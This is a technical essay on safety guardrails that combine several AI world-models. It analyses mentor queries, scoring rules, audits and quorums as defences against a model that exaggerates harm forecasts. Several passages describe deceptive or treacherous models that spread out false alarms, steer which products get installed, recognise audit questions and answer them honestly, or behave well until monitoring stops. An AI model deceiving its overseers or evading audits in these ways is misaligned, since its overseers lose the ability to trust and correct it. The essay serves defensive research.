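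The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 point and one that earns half a point. The agent learns to pick the better action more than half the time.

The agent's safety, though, depends on a false alarm. For any event that has never happened and that a program could recognise with limited computing power, the agent has a world-model that copies the true one but predicts zero reward forever after the event. This copy fits all the data, so with a high enough β it stays among the leading models, and the agent avoids the event unless the mentor causes it first. This works even if the designers never thought of the event. If the true model has a prior of 0.2 and the copy has a thousandth of that, a 95% guarantee requires a β of about 99.999%.

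The copy protects the agent from a catastrophe nobody foresaw, but for every harmless new action, a similar copy predicts harm. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to take an action the mentor would never take. The mentor can therefore clear false alarms only about actions the mentor sometimes takes. If the engineer would never pick backup product P, theory 5's warning about P can last indefinitely.

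### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) analyses the program from Cohen's post. The program takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model of the mentor gives it, and otherwise asks the mentor. In the update example, the lowest probability for installing is 2%, from theory 5, and the lowest for waiting is 1%, from the other theories. The program therefore installs the update 2% of the time, waits 1% of the time and asks the engineer the other 97%.

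Their first theorem limits the questions. If A is the number of available actions and w is the prior on the true model of the mentor, then over the program's whole lifetime

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

A finite sum of cubes doesn't limit the total number of questions. If the probability of asking at step t is 1/√t, the cubes add up to only about 2.6 however long the program runs, but the program asks about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and about 20,000 in the first hundred million. Under the theorem, the program can keep asking forever, as long as the questions become rarer.

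The limit is also very loose. With two actions, a prior of 0.2 and an α of 0.01, the true model stays in the credible set with at least 95% probability, but the right-hand side is 264 million, so the program could ask the mentor about each of its first 264 million decisions without exceeding the limit. Since α must be smaller than w, the limit grows with at least the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof would remove it.

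In a small simulation, the program asked far fewer questions than the theorem's limit. The mentor chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency by answering four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and question, the mentor says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 possible models. Each of the 20 runs had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a restaurant. The program asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client left. With equal priors, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50.

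But no model in the simulation had a goal. The models disagreed only because the program hadn't yet seen enough of the mentor's choices, and each answer from the mentor counted against many wrong models at once. Goal-directed models could spread out their false alarms so that each answer refutes only one model.

### Christiano's hard case

Christiano constructed such a case in the discussion under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. There are N hypotheses about the mentor, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each end in catastrophe. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis claims that the right action would be catastrophic, and the rest recommend it. With five hypotheses, of which the first is correct, the decisions might look like this:

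| Decision | Hypotheses for the right action | Hypotheses against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

In every row, four hypotheses agree and one objects. The objection is a false alarm in the first four rows, but in the last row it is the only thing that prevents a catastrophe. A system that can't tell which objections are false alarms has to ask the mentor about all of them. Christiano concluded that it needs N questions, which equals one divided by the prior on the correct hypothesis if all the priors are equal.

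Cohen pointed out that each answer removes a bad hypothesis, so the situation changes, but he agreed with the conclusion. In the table, four questions remove all the bad hypotheses before the fifth decision, so the exact maximum is N − 1. That makes no practical difference when N is large. If the correct hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the mentor may have to deal with almost a million false alarms, even though no hypothesis raises more than one.

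### Kosoy's limit on the questions

Kosoy replied with an algorithm that needs far fewer questions if bad hypotheses are rare. She assumes that the correct hypothesis has a prior of at least δ, and that all the malign hypotheses, meaning those that would mislead the system for their own ends, have a combined prior of at most ε. To keep the calculation simple, there are only two possible actions, and each hypothesis names the one that the mentor will choose. The system works like this:

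1. It discards every hypothesis with a prior below δ.
2. For each new decision, it adds up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action.
3. If one action's total is more than ε above the other's, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action, it takes that action.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor and removes every hypothesis that predicted the wrong answer.

The margin of ε ensures that malign hypotheses can't decide the result, because the winning action would have the higher total even without their support.

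Take an ε of 1% and a δ of 0.01%. At first, the system asks only when the two totals are within one percentage point of each other, so each answer removes about half the surviving weight. After about seven answers, only about 1% of the original weight is left. From then on, no lead can be larger than ε, so any disagreement leads to a question. Each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of 0.01% or more, and 1% of the weight can contain at most 100 of these. The total is roughly

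log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ = 6.6 + 100, or about 107 questions

If ε/δ is 2^100, the limit is useless, because a mentor who answered a billion questions a second would need about 40 trillion years to reach it. In Christiano's hard case, almost all the weight is on bad hypotheses, so ε is close to 1, δ is 1/N, and the limit is about N again.

Christiano accepted the argument when the mentor always makes the same choice in the same situation. When the mentor's choices vary, he expected a limit of around (ε/δ)², or 10,000 in the example, because a malign hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making one plainly false prediction.

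Kosoy's algorithm gives members less power than a worst-case rule does. At the start, a member with 5% of the weight can't trigger a question if the other 95% disagrees with it, because the gap is 90 percentage points. Theory 5 would therefore have no veto, but neither would an honest theory that was the only one to capture a fault in the server. Kosoy rules out this case by assuming that the system would be safe with any part of the prior that contained no malign hypotheses. This assumption fails for the committee of wise people that Bengio and colleagues use to justify the worst-case rule, because the committee's honest majority can be dangerously wrong.

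Another comment in the discussion warns against the similar assumption that following a non-malign hypothesis is always safe. A series of actions could be dangerous even if each one came from a different non-malign hypothesis.

### How many bad models would there be?

Cohen found the hard case "pretty preposterous". He argued that if the first thing a system observes is a paragraph of text, at least half of the models that start with more weight than the true one will have predicted something else. As long as this continues, the true model's share roughly doubles with each observation, so even a model with a prior of 2^−100 needs only about a hundred observations to gain a large share. He wasn't sure that this phase would ever end. If it did, the number of questions would depend on the ratio of treacherous models to correct ones, and he thought a number proportional to that ratio was acceptable.

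Christiano doubted that the ratio would be small. A full model of a person might take a trillion bits to describe, and he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit, the treacherous model would then have 2^100 times the weight of the intended one.

Cohen's best guess was that the treacherous model would be longer. It has to predict what the person would do and also decide when to give a false answer, so he thought the predicting part alone must be simpler. Christiano replied that a part isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it, and the shortest model of a person might work this way because people are compressible. The short program could contain something with goals of its own.

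Cohen and Christiano also discussed whether the number of bad models matters or their weight. Cohen noted that one question is enough to expose a single bad model, even if it has a thousand times the true model's weight. Christiano answered that if one treacherous model is 100 bits shorter than the intended one, there must be around 2^100 treacherous models, because padding the short one with useless bits produces others that are still no longer than the intended model.

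Kosoy suggested changing the prior so that it also accounts for how easy a hypothesis is to compute, which she hoped would remove the malign hypotheses' advantage. Christiano was wary of this because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior.

Nobody can settle this by measurement, because the models are far too large to write out and compare. A hospital can limit the number of bad models to six by using only six trained networks as its members. But then it is much less likely that any of them is exactly right, and Kosoy's limits and those of Cohen and colleagues both assume that a correct model is on the list.

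### Asking in unfamiliar situations

In more recent work, the agent asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar, rather than when its models disagree. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that makes a long series of decisions, each with some chance of an irreparable mistake. The agent can ask a mentor what they would do, and it aims to avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor while asking about a shrinking share of its decisions.

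Their first result is that no algorithm can do this in general. In the proof, situations fall into many separate groups, and the agent learns nothing about one group from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 groups and a million decisions, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It then has to guess in at least 9,000 groups, and gets about half of them wrong. Even if a wrong action carries an average catastrophe risk of one in 40,000, the agent has less than a one-in-50,000 chance of making all the decisions without a catastrophe, while a mentor who knows the right action in every group would have no risk of causing one.

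The second result is positive but needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by standard methods. The other is *local generalization*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent predicts the mentor's choice and asks the mentor when the mentor has never made that choice in a similar enough situation. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks.

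*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's even though some mistakes are permanent. The reward result matters for false alarms because an agent that blocks everything may avoid catastrophe but won't earn what the mentor earns.

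The number of questions the agent asks its mentor depends heavily on how many features describe a situation. For T decisions and n features, it grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants and smaller factors, a million decisions would require about 32,000 questions with one feature, 530,000 with ten and 930,000 with a hundred. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the reduction in questions is slight when there are many features. They suggest that starting with a set of the mentor's past decisions could reduce the number considerably, because the agent would not have to learn everything by asking.

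Theory 5 has no veto in these designs, because the decision to ask doesn't depend on any harm forecast. It depends on a measure of how similar two situations are, which the theorem assumes is perfect. In practice, another trained network might have to supply that measure. If that network exaggerated how unfamiliar some updates were, it could send them all to the engineer. It could do this repeatedly, because the engineer's answers show which action was right but not whether the situation was unfamiliar.

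### When the answers don't expose a false alarm

Cohen and colleagues admit that the assumption of a correct model is often unrealistic, since no computer model of a person will match the person exactly. Without that assumption, a theory can regain the weight it loses by raising a false alarm. Suppose the best honest theory gives each of the engineer's routine answers a probability of 95%, while theory 5 predicts them slightly better and gives each 96%. A false alarm that gives the engineer's actual answer only 2% divides theory 5's weight relative to the honest theory by 47.5. After 369 routine answers, theory 5 has regained that weight and can raise another false alarm. If one of the theories were exactly right, no rival could keep gaining weight relative to it.

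The mentor also has to know the right answer. Suppose the server has a hidden fault that only theory 4 captures. If theory 4 predicts that a careful engineer will wait, but the engineer installs the update because they don't know about the fault, theory 4 loses weight even though its warning was correct. Cohen and Hutter warn in their 2020 paper that a mentor who would never accidentally cause a disaster when acting alone may still fail to recognise a series of actions that leads to one. An engineer may therefore be more reliable at choosing an action than at approving the agent's complicated plan. In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for a high-stakes job if no mentor for that job is almost always safe.

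Asking takes time as well. If attackers have a 2% chance each month of getting into the unpatched server, waiting three days for the engineer adds about a 0.2% chance of a break-in, twice the risk of an outage from the update. If one false alarm stopped two hundred agents that share a guardrail, and the mentor took six minutes to answer each one, the last agent would wait 20 hours. These delays occur even if every answer is correct and the dishonest member immediately loses its veto. They would be longer if members tried to exhaust the mentor.

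The most serious limitation is that the engineer's choice is direct evidence about the engineer but only indirect evidence about the server. Theory 5 lost its veto in the first example because it predicted that the engineer would refuse. It could instead predict that the engineer will install the update, unaware of a fault that has a 1.1% chance of causing an outage. The engineer's approval would then fit theory 5 as well as the other theories, so it wouldn't count against theory 5. A theory that correctly described a real fault unknown to the engineer would make the same prediction.

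The hospital then has to decide whether the engineer's approval overrides the harm forecast. If it doesn't, theory 5 can keep blocking the update however often the engineer approves it. If it does, a false alarm leads only to a question and a delay, but the engineer can also overrule a true warning. The worst-case rule's guarantee no longer applies to such decisions, so the hospital's safety in them depends on the engineer's judgment.

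How the system asks can also affect the answer. If it mentions that one model forecasts an outage, a cautious engineer may wait just because of the warning. Theory 5 can predict this reaction, so the answer won't count as evidence against it, and the update stays blocked with the engineer's agreement. Cohen and colleagues' strongest results limit how far events can differ from what would have happened with the mentor in charge throughout. These results assume that the mentor behaves the same way whether or not the program has asked questions before. An engineer who knows that the system asks only when the models disagree might not meet this condition.

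Each update the engineer installs also provides direct evidence about the harm forecast, but rejected updates provide none, and it still takes 24 installations to remove theory 5.

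## Can audits expose exaggeration when blocked actions are never tried?

An engineer's answers mostly test what theory 5 predicts about the engineer. The hospital could test the theory's harm forecasts directly by installing some of the updates that the theory blocks. This gives the clearest evidence, but if a warning was true, installing the update is likely to cause the predicted harm. Audits that don't install blocked updates avoid this harm, but they mainly catch careless exaggeration.

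### Scoring a forecast that decides what happens

A *scoring rule* gives a forecaster a reward or penalty that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can do no better on average than to state the probability they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other statement does worse. The Brier score, for example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an outage counts as 1 and no outage as 0. A forecaster who believes the risk is p but reports r expects a penalty of

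p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The report affects only the (r − p)² part of the expected penalty, which is zero when the report is honest. If theory 5's actual risk estimate is 0.1% but its report is 1.1%, its expected penalty rises by 0.0001.

Even this small deterrent disappears when the forecast blocks the update, because there is no outcome to score. An honest forecast of 0.1% lets the update go ahead and carries an expected penalty of about 0.001, while a false alarm carries no penalty. So a member that cared only about its score would raise the false alarm, even if it didn't care what happened to the server.

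Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe the same problem in a market that pays experts for improving forecasts. A manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. One expert believes A's chance is 70% and agrees with the market about B. The market pays only for forecasts about the developer who gets the job, so this expert can earn nothing if the manager hires B. The expert can get A hired and make a profit by pushing B's forecast below 70%, although B was the better choice. The expert loses no money on the lie about B. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that bets on a decision nobody carries out are void.

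Othman and Sandholm first formalised this problem in 2010. They showed that if the manager always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy in such a market. Chen and colleagues extended the result to any decision rule that gives some action zero probability. Suppose two experts disagree only about an action that the manager will certainly not take. Any given report then has the same expected score for both of them, so they can't each expect to score strictly higher by reporting their own belief than by reporting the other's. Theories 1 and 5 are in this position while the update stays blocked.

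*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) calls a forecast observationally correct if it is right about every action that could occur, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the actions that can't. Theory 5's forecasts are observationally correct as long as the system obeys them.

### Trying blocked actions at random

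Chen and colleagues solve this by leaving every action some chance of being taken and scaling the scores accordingly. Suppose the hospital installs 1% of blocked updates anyway, chosen at random, and multiplies the penalties on those forecasts by 100. Theory 5's expected penalty is then the same as if the hospital always installed the update, so blocking the update no longer reduces that penalty.

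If the hospital tried only one blocked update in a million, it would have to multiply the penalty by a million. Chen and colleagues prove that the possible payments grow without limit as the chance of a trial approaches zero. They also doubt that a manager would really hire the worse developer because of a random draw. A hospital might be just as reluctant to install an update with a forecast 20% chance of causing an outage.

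Other schemes also need trials. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, study systems that only answer questions. One of their designs rewards the system only when nobody reads its answer, so the answer can't influence the outcome. At those times, however, the hospital would be installing updates without a guardrail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has forecasters compete so that one's gain is another's loss. One way it gets strict honesty about every action is to have the decision maker choose an action on which the forecasts differ, whenever there is one. A guardrail that did this would choose the contested actions that a worst-case rule is supposed to block.

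### What the trials cost

If the true risk of an outage is 0.1%, each harmless installation shifts the odds slightly against a member that forecast more. The number of harmless trials needed to shift them by a factor of 100 is

ln 100 / ln(0.999 / (1 − forecast))

| Member's forecast | Harmless trials needed | Average outages in that many trials if the forecast is right | Chance of at least one outage if the true risk is 0.1% |
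|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 4.2 | 2% |
| 5% | 92 | 4.6 | 9% |
| 1.1% | 458 | 5.0 | 37% |

The third column barely changes because a smaller forecast takes proportionally more trials to refute. If the forecast were true, a hospital that ran all the trials would have between four and five outages on average, or slightly more, regardless of the forecast's size.

If the 5% forecast is right, there is a 99% chance of at least one outage in the 92 trials. Even a sensible hospital that stops after the first outage or two can't expect to test a true warning without suffering the harm at least once. That is acceptable for a five-minute interruption that staff can reverse, but not for a catastrophe. Making trials rarer doesn't help, because it only spreads them out. If the hospital tries 1% of blocked updates, 458 trials require 45,800 blocks.

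Bad luck can also make a false warning look true. A single outage multiplies the odds in favour of the 1.1% forecast by eleven, and cancelling that out takes about 240 further harmless trials.

These numbers are much larger than the 24 installations that removed theory 5's veto, because those only had to reduce the theory's weight from 5% to just under 4%. With α at one in a million, removing the veto would take about 1,080 harmless installations.

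The trials can be of different updates, because the hospital can pool the evidence from every alarm a member raises. Pooling works well against a member that raises hundreds of alarms, but theory 5 needed only four false alarms to get backup product T installed. If the hospital had tried all four rejected products without an outage, the odds against theory 5 would have shifted by only 4%.

### Members that care about more than their score

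Chen and colleagues assume that experts care which action is taken only because it affects their scores, but theory 5 also has a preference among the actions themselves. Under the random trials, its false alarm adds 0.0001 to its expected penalty and cuts the chance that the update is installed from 100% to 1%. Exaggerating therefore benefits theory 5 if it values blocking the update at more than about 0.0001 penalty points.

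*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if rain is likely enough, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The mayor can remove the incentive to lie by subtracting from the forecaster's pay whatever the decision is worth to the forecaster. If the mayor knows each of these values only to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The mayor can always score the forecast, because the weather can be observed wherever the ceremony is held. But the hospital can't score a forecast about a blocked update, and it doesn't know what value theory 5 places on the decision.

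The hospital could instead leave the payments alone and move the threshold. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, analyse an AI agent that wants approval for an action and is also scored on its forecast of success. Under the Brier score, the agent will exaggerate its forecast to get approval by at most the square root of the ratio of the value of approval to the weight of the score. If the threshold is raised by that amount, exactly the agents that deserve approval get it, even though some of them misreport.

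For vetoes, this would mean that if blocking an action is worth a ten-thousandth of a penalty point, members will exaggerate its risk by up to one percentage point, so the hospital should raise its limit from 1% to 2%. This works only if the hospital knows how much blocking is worth to members and scores their forecasts, and if every member is willing to exaggerate. An honest member that correctly forecast a 1.5% risk would lose its veto over an action that the hospital wanted to block.

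Oesterheld and Conitzer prove in *Decision Scoring Rules* that when a principal always follows an expert's recommendation, the expert's payment can't strictly reward honesty about anything concerning the recommended action except its expected value to the principal. Rewarding accuracy in general leads the expert to recommend actions with predictable results, and leaving a server alone is often more predictable than updating it. Their solution is to give experts a share in the project's success and never let them profit from its failure. But training a network to pursue a project's success gives it a goal, which LawZero's consequence-invariant training is designed to avoid.

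Penalties for failed audits don't repair an ordinary scoring rule either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast influences the outcome, the report with the best expected score generally differs from what the expert believes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who is more likely to catch larger misreports. In one version of the model, the event's probability moves halfway towards the expert's forecast. An expert who starts from a belief of 30% may do best by reporting 20%, and multiplying the penalty by ten raises the best report only to 29%. Fixed pay combined with audit penalties makes honesty the best strategy, but only if the auditor can detect any error, and detecting errors is the difficulty when an update is blocked. Chan also notes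 that it's unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

### Rehearsals and staged installations

Besides randomisation and compensating experts for their stakes, *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists another solution: scoring forecasts on a proxy or on something observable before the decision. For the hospital, the obvious proxy is a rehearsal on a copy of the server, where an outage would harm nobody.

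A rehearsal exposes a member that forecasts a high risk for the copy too. But 458 installations on identical copies aren't 458 independent trials. If the 1.1% is the chance that the update contains a fault that always crashes this type of server, one successful rehearsal provides as much evidence as all 458. The hospital would still have to rehearse hundreds of different updates to test the forecast. Theory 5 can also avoid the test by forecasting 0.1% for the copy and 1.1% for the real server, which has hundreds of people using it at once. Some faults appear only under a full load, so a theory that doesn't exaggerate could make the same two forecasts.

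The hospital could also install the update on one ward's server at a time and keep a snapshot so that staff can restore the old version within minutes. Real evidence might be worth a few short interruptions on one ward. An exaggerated forecast from theory 5 could stop the whole project only if it covered the first ward, where the hospital can test it with little disruption. If the exaggeration affected only the last of 20 wards, the hospital would already have most of the benefit.

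Staging works only if the guardrail doesn't count a brief interruption on one ward as the specified harm. Otherwise, theory 5 could veto the trial. Staging also misses harms that appear only at full scale or after a long time, such as slow corruption of records that staff notice only after the snapshot has expired. Some actions, like permanently deleting an archive, have no reversible version.

### Requiring a mechanism

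Auditors could require a member to break its forecast into steps, some of which they can check. Suppose the danger under theory 5 is a memory leak, a fault that gradually uses up the server's memory. The theory gives an 11% chance of a leak and a 10% chance that a leak causes an outage, so the chance of an outage from a leak is 1.1%. The other theories also use the 10% figure but give only a 1% chance of a leak. Engineers can look for leaks on a copy long before anything fails. If they check 44 updates of this kind and find no leaks, the odds shift against theory 5 by a factor of 100. If they could observe only outages, they would need 458 real installations without an outage to get the same shift.

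The exaggeration in Theory 5 could instead be in the other step, with a 2% chance of a leak and a 55% chance that a leak causes an outage. Checking for leaks would then take 454 updates. But engineers can create leaks on a copy, and if seven separate leaks cause no outage, the odds favoring 10% over 55% rise by a factor of more than 100.

A forecast is hard to exaggerate when its stated mechanism has several testable steps. A goal-directed member would do better to choose a mechanism whose steps are as hard to observe as the outage, such as a coincidence that happens only on the live server. It might also state a mechanism unrelated to how it produced the forecast. The results of Gupta and colleagues suggest that a model's written reasoning can leave out what shaped its verdict.

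The requirement also reduces safety, because a hospital that ignored every warning without a testable mechanism would ignore some accurate ones. For example, an honest network may have learned that updates from a certain supplier fail one time in fifty without having learned why.

### Checking whether forecasts fit together

Some forecasting errors can be detected without observing an outcome. An outage that lasts more than an hour can't be more likely than an outage of any length, so a member that forecasts otherwise must be wrong about at least one of them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) built ten such checks and measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Models with fewer violations tended to forecast more accurately, with a correlation above 0.9 for some checks on conditional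 probabilities.

A small exaggeration can pass these checks. Suppose a network forecasts a 1.1% chance of an outage but, when asked separately, gives a 99.9% chance of no outage. The two should add up to 100%. On Paleka and colleagues' measure, the violation is about 0.005, and they count a check as failed only at 0.01 or above, roughly the violation when a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. A 5% outage forecast with the same 99.9% answer would fail, with a violation of about 0.038. Auditors could set a stricter limit for rare harms, but that could also fail honest models, because their answers vary slightly each time.

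A member passes consistency checks, however strict the limit, if its exaggerated forecasts are consistent with one another. Theory 5 is a single probability model of the world, so its forecasts obey the rules of probability. The checks can catch only members that distort some answers without adjusting the related ones, as a neural network might.

Failing a check is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest networks fail too. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that systems based on language models often break basic rules when they answer related questions separately. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), however, most models did very well on two simple checks that compared the probabilities they gave to different outcomes of the same event. An auditor should therefore ask related questions separately, so the member has less chance to make its answers match.

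Better training may make consistency checks even less useful. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training models on the outcomes of their forecasts reduces inconsistencies even when consistency isn't a target. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy particular checks, but it didn't become more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

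Auditors can run a more pointed check by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the harm. Theory 5 wants product T because T lets programs delete old backups without approval. Auditors could describe T to it again without that feature but otherwise unchanged. If its forecast of an outage then rose from 0.1% to 1.1%, the forecast would depend on something other than the risk of an outage. However, the auditors have to guess which detail matters, and a member that recognises an artificial question can avoid detection by answering it honestly.

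### Counting who blocks what

The hospital can also record which member blocked which action, whether any other member objected, and what happened instead. Suppose a member blocks 2% of safe updates by honest mistake. If ten of this year's updates would replace part of the guardrail, the chance that the member would block four or more of them through independent errors is only about one in 30,000, so such a pattern would deserve an investigation.

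But an auditor who searched a thousand similar groups of updates would have about a 3% chance of finding a pattern this striking by luck. The errors also may not be independent, since all ten updates might touch the same fragile component. The hospital could guard against lucky finds by listing the suspicious groups before looking at the record, starting with updates that would remove or test a member. To check for a shared hazard, it could ask whether the other members see one, but if only one member captures the hazard, the others could not tell whether it exists.

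Such statistics work best against a member that needs many vetoes to reach its goal. A single veto can't show a pattern, and even theory 5's four vetoes in favour of T would look like honest caution if the rejected products all shared some technical feature that T lacked.

### Telling a goal from a bias

Enough trials can show that a member's forecasts are too high for some class of actions, but they seldom show why. In Lovén and Tarkoma's model, a misreport looks exactly like an honest report from an agent with a different belief. They show that the number of outcomes needed to detect a misreport at all generally grows with the inverse square of its size, so a misreport half as large takes four times as many outcomes to detect.

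Whether the hospital can correct the error depends on why the member exaggerates. Suppose an audit finds that a member overstates the risk of certain updates by a factor of eleven, and the hospital then divides those forecasts by eleven. If the member is honest but biased, its corrected forecasts will be about right. But a goal-directed member that knows about the correction can raise its forecast from 1.1% to just over 11%, which keeps the update blocked.

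This suggests testing for a goal by telling the members about the correction and seeing whose forecasts rise. An honest member has no reason to respond, because the correction doesn't change the risk. But a member that expects the test can keep its forecasts unchanged until the hospital stops watching, giving up a few vetoes in the meantime.

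## Do caps and quorums limit a single veto, and what safety do they cost?

If the hospital can't find out whether a member exaggerates, it could limit the effect of any single forecast, honest or not. The simplest way is a cap, such as treating every forecast above 50% as 50%. Theory 5's forecast of 1.1% is below that cap but above the hospital's 1% limit, so it still blocks the update. If the hospital lowers the cap to 0.9%, no forecast can exceed the limit, and the guardrail will allow even an update that will probably crash the server according to every theory.

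A ceiling on forecasts limits a single theory's veto more effectively in a system that averages them. With a ceiling of 10%, theory 5 can add at most half a percentage point to the average, which is too little to block the update. But a true warning of certain disaster from a theory with the same weight would also count as only 10%.

Under the worst-case rule, a useful limit on vetoes has to depend on something other than the size of the forecast, such as how much weight the objectors have, how many there are, or how often they object.

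### Limits on weight

The hospital can remove theory 5's veto by raising α from 0.04 to 0.06, which drops theory 5, with its weight of 0.05, from the credible set and keeps the other four theories in.

Limiting vetoes weakens the safety guarantee, which holds with a probability of at least 1 − α/(prior on the true theory). If the five current weights are used as the priors and α is 0.06, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 85% if theory 1 is true, but only 40% if theory 4 is true. If theory 5 is true, there is no guarantee. To protect theory 4 with 95% probability, the hospital would need an α below 0.005, and then almost any theory with a weight above 0.5% would have a veto. In general, protecting a theory with 95% probability requires giving vetoes to theories with about one-twentieth of its weight.

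Proposition 4.3 in the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues has no cut-off and instead lets each theory's influence grow with its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action:

true probability of harm ≤ highest value of (posterior weight × harm forecast) / (δ × prior on the true theory)

This follows from the lower limit on the true theory's weight that Proposition 4.5 also uses. The limit makes the true theory's entry on the right-hand side at least as large as its forecast.

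The division undoes much of the benefit. Suppose theory 1 is true, with a prior of 0.40, and the hospital wants a 95% guarantee. The divisor is 0.02, so theory 1's unexaggerated forecast of 0.1% becomes a bound of 2%, which blocks the update. With an 80% guarantee, the divisor is 0.08 and theory 1's entry falls to 0.5%. Theory 5's forecast would then have to exceed 1.6% to block the update, and the forecast of a theory with a weight of 1% would have to exceed 8%. But for the same 80% guarantee, the credible set could use an α of just under 0.08, which would exclude theory 5.

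Bengio and colleagues call Proposition 4.3 the weak bound and point out that the division can push it far above 100%. Its advantage is that it avoids the credible set, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior weights alone. The hospital could also drop the division and block only when weight times forecast exceeds 1%. Theory 5 would then need a forecast above 20% to trigger a block, but so would a theory of the same weight whose forecasts are not exaggerated, and the hospital would lose the guarantee.

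### Requiring more than one objector

Under a *quorum*, the system blocks an action only if at least k members forecast a risk above the threshold. This is the same as comparing the threshold with the kth-highest forecast, so a quorum of one is the worst-case rule. In the hospital example, the second-highest forecast is 0.1%, so the update goes ahead under a quorum of two.

Statisticians measure resistance to bad inputs by the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of bad inputs that can move a result without limit. One bad value is enough to do this to an average, while a median takes about half the values, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) explains. A trimmed average, which first discards a fixed number of values at each end, falls in between. If it discards k values at each end, it breaks down once there are k + 1 bad values, according to *Multidimensional trimming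 based on projection depth*.

Harm forecasts can't exceed 100%. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions a disputed adaptation for bounded values, which counts a result as broken when bad inputs push it to the edge of its range. By that test, a single member can still break the maximum by forecasting 100%, but not the average, since one of eleven equally weighted members can move it by only about nine percentage points. For a guardrail, though, the relevant limit is the threshold. If ten members each forecast 0.1%, the eleventh can push the average over a 1% threshold by forecasting just over 10%.

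With eleven members, the maximum, a trimmed maximum and the median compare like this:

| Rule | False alarms needed to force a block | Members that must miss or hide a hazard for it to get through |
|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast | 1 | 11 |
| Highest forecast after dropping the top two | 3 | 9 |
| Median | 6 | 6 |

Raising the quorum by one lets the system ignore one more false objector, but it also requires one more member to notice a real hazard.

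Suppose up to f members might raise false alarms together. The quorum k must be at least f + 1, or they could block an action on their own. The same quorum applies to true warnings, which the dishonest members may not support. To guarantee a stop, at least f + 1 honest members must therefore recognise the hazard, so the group needs at least 2f + 1 members even if every honest member sees the danger.

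A quorum discards a lone warning whether it is false or true. No formula that uses only forecasts and weights can avoid this, because a lone false warning and a lone true one can produce the same numbers. The guarantee of Proposition 4.5 depends only on the true theory's forecast, so under a quorum of two it holds only if another member of the credible set forecasts at least as much harm.

Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove a related limit for guardrails that inspect programs. No algorithm can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one and allow all the rest. With bounds on memory and running time, the problem is solvable in principle but still intractable. The theorem doesn't determine how many errors of each kind a designer should accept.

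### Honest errors and shared goals

Quorums work very well against honest mistakes. With six honest members that each wrongly object to 2% of safe actions, independently, a quorum of two cuts the share of safe actions blocked from 11% to 0.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026), which describes a defence against malicious instructions hidden in the text an AI reads, gives a general bound. The layers of a neural network vote on whether the text contains such instructions. If each of N voters raises a false alarm with a probability of at most b, and the quorum is a share q of the voters that is larger than b, then

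chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2N(q − b)²)

If twenty voters err independently, each 10% of the time, a majority rule gives a false alarm at most 0.2% of the time.

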